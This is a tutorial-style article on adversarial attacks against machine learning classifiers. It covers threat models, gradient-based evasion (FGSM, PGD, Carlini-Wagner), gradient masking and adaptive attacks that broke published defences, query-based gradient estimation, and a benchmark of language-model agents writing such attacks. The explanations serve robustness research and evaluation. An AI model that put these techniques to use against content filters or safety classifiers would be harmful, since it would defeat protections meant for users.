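# What attackers need to attack or copy a machine learning model: gradients, queries and extraction

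## What can an attacker know about a model, and what can it ask of it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. Spam filters were among the first targets. In 2004 researchers showed that a sender could get past a simple linear filter by altering a message. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such alterations, which also worked on neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tell this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the catalogue of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. They put the number of papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,000.

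The results in those papers depend heavily on what the attacker can see. Someone who has downloaded a model can calculate exactly how each pixel of a picture affects the answer. Someone who can only upload pictures and read the resulting tags has to find this out by trial and error, and someone who can't query the model at all has to guess.

### A filter with four weights

A trained model is a function. It takes numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) and returns numbers, and the constants inside it, which training has set, are its weights. Consider an image filter that either blocks a picture or allows it, and shrink it until it fits on one line. The pictures have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model has four weights:

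$$z_{\text{block}} = 4x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_{\text{allow}} = x_1 + x_2$$

These two results are the logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each class. For the picture (0.5, 0.6) they come to 1.4 and 1.1. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each of them and dividing by the total:

$$p_{\text{block}} = \frac{e^{1.4}}{e^{1.4}+e^{1.1}} \approx 0.574$$

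That leaves 0.426 for "allow". The label is the class with the larger probability, here "block". A real filter stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, but it produces the final probabilities and label in the same way.

The loss is a measure of the model's error on a picture with a known right answer. The usual choice is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. If "block" is right, the loss here is 0.554. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the picture to push the loss up, and the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value, gives the direction:

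$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -3\,p_{\text{allow}} \approx -1.28, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = 2\,p_{\text{allow}} \approx 0.85$$

So the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. A shift of 0.07 in each gives the picture (0.43, 0.67), the logits 1.05 and 1.10, and the label "allow". (The decision boundary, where the label changes, is the line $3x_1 = 2x_2$; a shift of 0.06 would have landed exactly on it.)

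Computing that gradient required the weights. Without them, the attacker could still darken the first pixel by 0.01 and see the probability of "block" fall from 0.574 to 0.567. Dividing that change by 0.01 gives a fair estimate of the slope in that direction. But if the filter returns only its label, the answer is "block" both times, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the query.

### Fooling a model and copying it

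The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. An attack that uses such inputs on a trained model is an evasion attack. It is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. This distinction disappears for a filter with two classes, though the direction of the error still matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

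Model extraction instead aims to copy the model's behaviour or recover its weights. An attacker can copy the little filter's behaviour with two queries, by sending the pictures (1, 0) and (0, 1) and taking the logarithm of $p_{\text{block}}/p_{\text{allow}}$ each time. The results, 3 and −2, determine every probability the filter can return, but not its four weights. A filter with the weights 3, −2, 0 and 0 would give identical answers, so a copy can match the original's behaviour perfectly and still have different weights. Larger models are far harder to copy, and copies of them vary in how closely they match the original.

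Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as a violation of integrity and extraction as a violation of privacy, in this case the model's. The two are linked in practice. As they point out, extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has recovered the weights can then use methods that need them.

### From the weights down to no answer at all

An attacker with the most access has the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this level of access. They can compute gradients and run the model as often as their hardware allows, with nobody monitoring what they do.

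The next level down is score access, where the attacker sends inputs and sees a probability or similar score for every class. Some content filters provide this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a filter for text and images that returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category of harmful content. The filter is free to use, up to a rate limit.

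Services that recognise thousands of kinds of object tend to return only the top few scores. Google Cloud's label detection returns ten labels by default, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked an earlier version of the service in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, its scores did not add up to one, so they were not probabilities, and the service published no list of its labels. An attacker who sees only the top scores may find that the class they want is not among those returned.

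With label-only access, which cryptographers call the hard-label setting, an attacker sees the model's predicted label but no scores. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of Google Photos, which in 2018 tagged a user's pictures without showing a number beside the tag. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) gave another example, a face recognition tool that returns only "match" or "no match". Their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") covers 164 attacks on image classifiers.

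In the most restricted case, the attacker cannot query the target at all. Suya and colleagues describe someone who writes malware to get past a filter on the victim's side. The attacker sends the file once and gets no response that could improve the next attempt. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate, a model they hold, and hopes it also works on the target.

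The order is by level of detail, not by how many answers the attacker can collect. The same survey mentions a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker never sees the weights but can send as many queries as they like.

### Three boxes, and what they leave open

The usual vocabulary is coarser than this. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack by the attacker's knowledge:

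- White-box attacks assume "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses, such as the number of layers).
- Black-box attacks assume minimal knowledge and sometimes none. The attacker "might have query access" but knows nothing else about how the developer trained the model.
- Grey-box attacks cover the range in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, or might have data from the same distribution as the training data.

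The list under "white-box" does not mention the weights, though "full knowledge" presumably includes them. The NIST document's passage on white-box evasion mentions the architecture and parameters, but not the training data. This difference matters because someone who downloads an open model often gets the weights without the training data, which makes them a grey-box attacker by the general definition and a white-box attacker by the passage on evasion. The second definition is more useful for gradient-based attacks, since computing gradients doesn't require the training data. Differentiating the four-weight filter, for example, did not require knowing what it had learned from. In this narrower sense, white-box access means having the architecture and the weights, and so being able to compute gradients.

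"Black-box" is less specific. The phrase "might have query access" covers both an attacker who gets a million scored answers and one who cannot send a single input. Elsewhere, the NIST document lists query access among the attacker's capabilities, with "labels or model confidences" as the possible returns, and separates black-box evasion attacks that use scores from those that use only the final label. But it has no class for attacks that use the top few scores, and its definition of black-box gives no number of queries. An attacker who has data much like the training data counts as grey-box, whatever the model returns.

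*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and training data, and any randomness it uses when run. If the weights are secret, the list also covers whether the attacker can send queries and what type of output comes back. The paper argues that any compelling threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

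That position has a long history in cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and hold that a secret is legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker with query access cannot extract it. By this standard, a model's weights make a poor key. The owner can replace them only by training a new model, which is slow and expensive if the model is large, and whether queries can extract them is an open question that depends on the model and on what it returns.

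### The axes of Suya and colleagues

The taxonomy in *SoK* divides the single black-box category along three axes. The first is the feedback from each query: the label only, the scores of the top $k$ classes, or the scores of all classes. The second is whether the attacker can query interactively, using each answer to adjust the next input before committing to a final one. The third is the quality and quantity of the auxiliary data, which is the data the attacker has at the start. The survey's body counts these as separate axes. Quality is the overlap with the distribution of the target's training data, in the inputs or in the labels, and it can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity is whether there is enough data to train a useful model.

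Ready-made models complicate the last axis, because an attacker with no data can still download a classifier trained on data very like the target's. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data, but judge data quality by what the downloaded model was trained on. That seems right, because overlap with the target's training data helps the attacker whether they hold the data themselves or only a model trained on it.

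The grid has 24 cells, and in 2023 the survey found no attack designed for half of them. No attack in any column was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, even though anyone can collect roughly that from the internet. The top-$k$ column contained only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, even though commercial services commonly return only the top-$k$ outputs.

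To see whether the top-$k$ gap was easy to fill, Suya and colleagues adapted a strong full-score attack to a target that reveals only its top label and that label's score. With up to 100,000 queries per image, their version clearly beat the earlier attack for this setting, but it mostly did worse than an attack that uses only the label. An ideal attacker could always ignore the score, so this result reflects the state of the research rather than the value of the score. The number of queries a published attack uses is therefore an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one, on what an attacker with the same access needs.

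### What a complete threat model states

Access and data are still only part of a threat model, the statement of what a given attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues ask for the goal as well, and for a limit on the attacker's means. In evasion that is normally a perturbation limit. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one, the attack counts only when

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

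where $\mathcal{D}$ is a stated measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a small number. For images $\mathcal{D}$ is often the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value; by that measure the attack on the four-weight filter had size 0.07. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values have changed at all. None of them matches what real attackers care about. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as they please so long as it still does its damage. The norms do make claims checkable: if a defence promises to withstand $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 may be an interesting discovery, but it does not refute the promise.

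The attacker also has a query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion all limit it. An extraction attack needs a query budget too, but it has no original input to stay close to, so its threat model must specify how good the copy has to be instead of a perturbation limit.

Here are two complete threat models for one image filter. They differ only in the last row.

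| | Threat model A | Threat model B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a picture that the filter blocks comes out as "allow" | the same |
| Perturbation limit | 0.05 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1 | the same |
| Knowledge of the model | architecture and training algorithm, but not the weights | the same |
| Auxiliary data | none, and no ready-made model | the same |
| Query budget | 100,000 pictures, sent interactively | the same |
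| Answer to each query | the scores of both classes | the label only |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives an idea of how much the last row of the table can matter. They attacked one classifier of everyday photographs at three levels of access, each time limiting the perturbation to 0.05 and targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. With all scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score visible, it succeeded on 93.6% and took a median of 49,624. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90% (of a smaller sample, 100 images instead of 1,000), but the median rose to 2.7 million queries, 27 times the budget in the table.

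Getting a model to assign an image to one chosen class out of many is harder than getting the image across a filter's single boundary. The figures also date from 2018. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but they did not specify the level of access.

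## What do gradients give an attacker who holds the weights?

A gradient helps only a little with two pixels. Each pixel of the four-weight filter can get brighter or darker, so an attacker without the weights could try all four combinations. Real pictures have far too many combinations for that. Inception v3, an image classifier that researchers have often attacked, takes 268,203 numbers as input. Nearly every pattern of small changes to those numbers has almost no effect on the output, but an attacker with the weights can use the gradient to calculate a pattern that has a large effect.

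### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by its own weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may move each input by 0.01. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering the others adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score per input, or 1.0 in total. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose each direction, most of the effects cancel out. The score then typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much, even though each input moves by the same amount.

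The effects of aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, while those of random changes add up only in proportion to its square root, so the gap between them widens as the input grows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to explain why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

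A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss nearly is. If $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for input $i$, then a small change $\delta$ gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose the perturbation limit allows each $\delta_i$ to be at most $\epsilon$ in size. Each term of the sum is then largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. Doing this for all inputs at once is the fast gradient sign method:

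$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the right label. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the label they want and subtracts instead of adding. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the untargeted attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

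They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), however, found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line between the two pictures. Both findings can be true, since a path with many slight bends may still run close to a straight line. The attack only needs the slope at the starting point to be a good enough guide for the length of one step.

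### All the slopes in one backward pass

The loss is a single number at the end of a chain of calculations. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from that number and works back towards the input. In the four-weight filter, it first finds how the loss changes with each logit. When "block" is the right answer, the slopes are $p_{\text{block}} - 1 = -0.426$ for the "block" logit and $p_{\text{allow}} = 0.426$ for the "allow" logit. Multiplying these by the weights gives the same gradient as before:

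$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = 4(-0.426) + 1(0.426) \approx -1.28, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = -1(-0.426) + 1(0.426) \approx 0.85$$

Both pixels use the same two logit slopes. A third pixel would need two more multiplications but could reuse those slopes. This reuse happens at every layer of a deep network, so one backward pass gives the slope for every input and takes only a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass. Estimating a single gradient of Inception v3 by changing one input at a time would take 268,204 forward passes, though attackers who can only send queries have ways to estimate one with fewer passes.

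### Many small steps

A long step can overshoot the region where the linear approximation holds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can repeat it from other points in case one run fails.

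Getting stuck turned out to matter less than one might expect. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and trained networks on the pictures PGD produced. This is adversarial training, which looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst change the attacker can find:

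$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. Training depends heavily on the conjecture, because if PGD misses the worst change, the network never trains on it.

### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and makes the loss as large as possible. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Their attack minimises

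$$\|\delta\|_p + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. The term $f$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, it stops falling, and the attack can concentrate on shrinking the change. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops caring as soon as the target draws level, while a larger $\kappa$ demands a more confident mistake.

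The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the attack barely changes the picture, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest value that worked. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values per picture and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes one step. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which stays in that range for any $w$, and optimised $w$.

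On the four-weight filter, $f$ is $3x_1 - 2x_2$ until the label changes, so an attacker can calculate the shortest path to the boundary without a search. From (0.5, 0.6), the shortest path in the $\ell_2$ norm darkens the first pixel by 0.069 and brightens the second by 0.046. Its length is 0.083, compared with 0.085 for shifting both pixels by 0.06. The first pixel changes more because it has the larger weight. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, changing the second pixel less than the first would waste part of the second pixel's allowance.

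Using logits in $f$ was important. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST, and when they computed the same difference from probabilities instead of logits, success with randomly chosen targets fell from 100% to 44%. When a network is confident, the probability of a wrong class is close to zero and barely changes as the picture changes, so its gradient gives the attack little guidance.

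### When the input comes in whole units

All these methods treat a pixel's value as a number that can change by any amount. In a stored image, that value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo a very small change. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by trying neighbouring whole values one pixel at a time, which never failed in their experiments.

Bytes in a file are harder. The byte 65 is no more like 66 than like 200, so there is nothing to nudge, and the attacker has to replace one value with another. Greedy coordinate gradient search uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of replacements and then tests them. A classifier that reads raw bytes, such as the one Gmail uses to identify file types, usually begins by looking up a vector $e_v$ for each byte value $v$. One backward pass gives the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the vector at each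 position $i$. The estimated effect of replacing byte $a$ with byte $b$ at that position is

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

If the attacker can edit 1,000 positions without breaking the file, there are 255,000 possible single replacements, and the attacker can rank them all with this formula after one backward pass. The ranking is rough because the linear approximation holds only for small steps, and the jump from one byte's vector to another's is much larger. So the attacker takes perhaps 500 candidates, often partly at random from the top of the ranking, and runs a forward pass on each to compute its actual loss. The candidate with the best loss becomes the new input, and the process repeats.

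An earlier gradient-based attack is the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which Carlini and Wagner describe in their review of previous methods. It uses gradients to score how much changing each pair of pixels would favor the target class, changes the highest-scoring pair, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered too many pixels.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Since these attacks all follow gradients, a defender might try to remove them, for example by multiplying both logits of the four-weight filter by 100. This leaves every picture's label and the decision boundary unchanged. But for the picture (0.5, 0.6), the logits are now 140 and 110, the probability of "allow" is about $10^{-13}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of "block" to exactly 1. The computed loss is zero and its gradient is useless, yet the picture (0.43, 0.67) still gets past the filter. This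 is called gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail although the model is no more robust than before.

Defensive distillation, a well-regarded defence of the mid-2010s, worked similarly. It trained a second network on the first one's softened probabilities, and cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to very large inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attack on logits reached 100%.

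Gradient masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident after training that the limited precision of floating-point numbers made their gradients zero. Using a loss built from logits avoided the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found a defence that took the logarithm of the exponential of its outputs. This step has no mathematical effect, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and they broke the defence after removing it.

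*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sorts masking defences by cause and gives a way round each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel. The attacker runs the real model forwards, but on the way back pretends that the step left its input unchanged. Rounding the filter's pixels to the nearest 0.01 makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, and this trick brings back −1.28 and 0.85.
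- Some defences alter the input or the network at random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run the picture through a long loop of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave alone, which makes it unnecessary to differentiate the loop.

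The same paper lists symptoms a tester can look for. An attacker with the weights can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, the gradients are probably unreliable. The same is true if one big step works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with a different one.

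k-Winners-Take-All is a defence that masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump at the slightest change to the input. Its designers claimed that an adversarially trained version had 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Networks with ordinary adversarial training are far more accurate under attack, so the masking had made the network weaker.

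Tests of this kind can also indicate that a defence is not hiding its gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress a picture and reconstruct it before classifying it. One of them held up well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed badly against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. Two others, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. For one of those two, attacks with the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected when a defence does not hide its gradients.

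### Defences tested and broken

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, and published defences have a poor record against such attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017 and got past all ten. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masking gradients, and the study's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

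By 2020, designers evaluated nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and still broke them all with well-known tools. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that added noise to a picture and checked whether the logits changed in an unusual way. It caught standard attacks because PGD leaves the network unusually confident in the wrong answer, and the Carlini-Wagner attack stops right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make the altered picture's logits match those of an ordinary picture from another class, so that the network was not too confident and the picture was not too close to the boundary. The simpler version of the detector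 caught 17% of these pictures. It caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

They argued that no one could automate this work, because every defence needed its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with language-model agents, which received a paper and its code and had to write the attack. The best agent on real research code succeeded against 21% of 51 defences. Another broke 75% of 24 textbook versions but only 13% of the real ones. Giving the agent a published attack on the defence made little difference. These results come from models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. By early 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

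In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defence that scaled well, came with a proof of robustness and worked in practice. Adversarial training holds up in tests, but it is hard to scale to large models, reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

### Why defenders assume the attacker has the weights

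Testing a model against an attacker who has the weights is useful even though the weights of many deployed models are secret, because tests are meant to find failures and a stronger attacker finds more of them. Mądry and colleagues measured 64% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against black-box attacks transferred from surrogate models, and 46% against white-box attacks. A defender who had run only the first test would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

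In white-box testing, the tester can use gradients, but can also treat the model as a black box and send it as many inputs as the hardware allows. This second approach may be the better attack against a defence with masked gradients.

Attacks can't prove that a model is safe. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 0.02, the model is not robust at 0.02. If it finds nothing, there may be no harmful change of that size, or the search may have been too weak. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on actual robustness. Some defences do come with proofs, notably randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the changes these proofs cover are typically too small for the eye to detect, and the computation required is substantial.

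### Testing under a compute limit

The strength of a search depends partly on how much computing goes into it. The usual benchmark, RobustBench, ranks defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one looks for the nearest point across the boundary, and one uses no gradients. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead assembled sets of attacks to fit a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture, counting both forward and backward passes. They chose the sets using 17 defended models and checked them on 13 others.

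With 12,000 passes and AutoAttack's perturbation limits, the new sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons on those 13 models. They did best under $\ell_2$ limits, where they left accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average. Under $\ell_\infty$ limits, which researchers have studied most, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points. The difference was sometimes much larger for a single model. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, AutoAttack left one classifier of everyday photographs with 20.3% accuracy. The new attacks reduced that to 16.8% with 4,000 passes and 15.5% with 12,000, so AutoAttack's figure overrated the model by almost five points.

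More passes can lower the measured figure but never raise it, because the tester keeps the smallest harmful change found so far. If a new model's figure after 4,000 passes is already lower than an established model's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the remaining passes.

Adversarial training has improved, but its protection is still narrow. The best CIFAR-10 models in the study kept about 68% accuracy when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, or about 0.031 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), up from 47% in 2018. One of them fell to 9.5% when the limit applied instead to the total size of the changes (an $\ell_1$ limit of 12). Rankings also depend on the size of the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

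Every attack in their pool follows gradients, and they warn that the pool can't fairly assess a defence that masks gradients. On the four-weight filter with rounded pixels, all of these attacks would compute a gradient of zero.

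## How do confidence scores stand in for gradients?

An attacker who can send queries can estimate the slope even when the gradient is zero. Suppose the filter rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.01 and the picture is (0.5, 0.6). With the first pixel raised to 0.6, the filter gives "block" a probability of 0.646, so the loss is 0.437. With it lowered to 0.4, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss therefore falls by 0.256 as the pixel rises by 0.2, a slope of −1.28, which is the same as backpropagation gave for the unrounded filter. The rounding makes no difference because the two pictures are much further apart than 0.01.

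This calculation is a central difference. If $h$ is the size of the step and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Comparing the original picture with only one changed version takes fewer queries, because every pixel can share the same starting query, but it is less accurate. Raising the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a slope of −1.17. A smaller step would reduce the error, up to a point. If the filter rounded its scores to two decimals, it would return 0.57 whether the first pixel was 0.50 or 0.49, and the attacker would measure a slope of zero.

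Estimating gradients by central differences takes many queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. The method takes two queries per value, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a PGD attack with 20 steps would need about six million.

### One batch of pixels at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made this affordable by never measuring a full gradient. The name is short for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising with function values alone. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective uses logits, while their attacker saw only probabilities. Taking logarithms closes that gap, since the softmax total cancels out:

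$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$$

Their attack measured 128 slopes at a time, changed those 128 values and moved on to others. It also searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the 299 by 299 that Inception v3 takes, so it had to choose 3,072 numbers instead of 268,203.

The untargeted version fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. It measured up to 192,000 slopes per image, which took up to 384,000 queries. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it had no fixed perturbation limit. Its average $\ell_2$ change was 1.199, about three times the white-box attack's 0.373.

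The attack had failed on one photograph of a bagel, so Chen and colleagues used it for a harder test, which was to make the model classify the photograph as a grand piano, a class it had given a probability of 0.0006%. This time the attack enlarged its search space in stages, from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128, and concentrated on regions where it had already made large changes. It first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the stages, it had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

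### A rough direction is enough

Much of this effort goes into making the gradient estimate more accurate than an attack needs. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) took the true signs of the gradient, kept a random 20% of them and replaced the rest with random signs. With these signs, a single step of the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation limit of 0.05, still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 photographs.

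The linear model with 10,000 inputs makes this less surprising. The attack changes the score by 1.0 when every sign is right. If 2,000 signs are right and the rest are random, the 2,000 inputs contribute 0.2, and the other 8,000 mostly cancel out, adding or subtracting about 0.009. The total is about a fifth of the full effect, but about twenty times the effect of random noise of the same size.

An attacker can get a rough direction cheaply by measuring slopes along random directions instead of along single pixels. Ilyas and colleagues took their method from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of techniques for optimising without derivatives. The attacker draws a vector $u$ that has a random number for every pixel value, adds a little of it to the picture for one query and subtracts the same amount for another. The difference in loss gives the slope along $u$. Multiplying $u$ by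 that slope, and averaging over $n$ such draws, gives the estimate:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_j)-L(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the step, and the entries of each $u_j$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

On the four-weight filter, whose gradient is (−1.28, 0.85), suppose the first direction is (1, 1). The slope along it is −0.43, so it contributes (−0.43, −0.43). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of −2.13 and contributes (−2.13, 2.13). The average of the two contributions is (−1.28, 0.85), which is the exact gradient because the directions are perpendicular and the gradient has only two components. The first direction alone gets the sign of the second pixel wrong, but a small step along its contribution still raises the loss. In general, the contribution is $u$ times the slope along $u$, so it points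 in a direction that increases the loss unless the slope is zero.

### How weak steps add up

With far fewer queries than pixels, the estimate is poor. Its quality is the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, which is 1 for the right direction and 0 for a right angle. Suppose the attacker measures the slopes along $q$ random perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions. Each direction captures on average $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so projecting the gradient onto all of them gives

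$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{q}{d}$$

For 100 directions and 150,528 values, this is 0.00066, and the cosine is near 0.026. The attacker has spent 200 queries on a direction in which a short step raises the loss 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. (The vectors in NES are not exactly perpendicular, but with so many dimensions they come very close.)

Many such steps together still succeed because their errors are independent and largely cancel, while their small components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same, 100 steps of length 1 would move about 2.6 along it and drift about 10 sideways, so the cosine between the total change and the gradient would be about 0.25.

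The perturbation limit also allows a much larger change than a white-box attack needs. The white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' test needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.373. A limit of 0.05 per value allows Inception v3's input to change by up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 25.9$, about 70 times as far. Most of a change can therefore go in directions that don't help the attack and still leave enough in the one that does.

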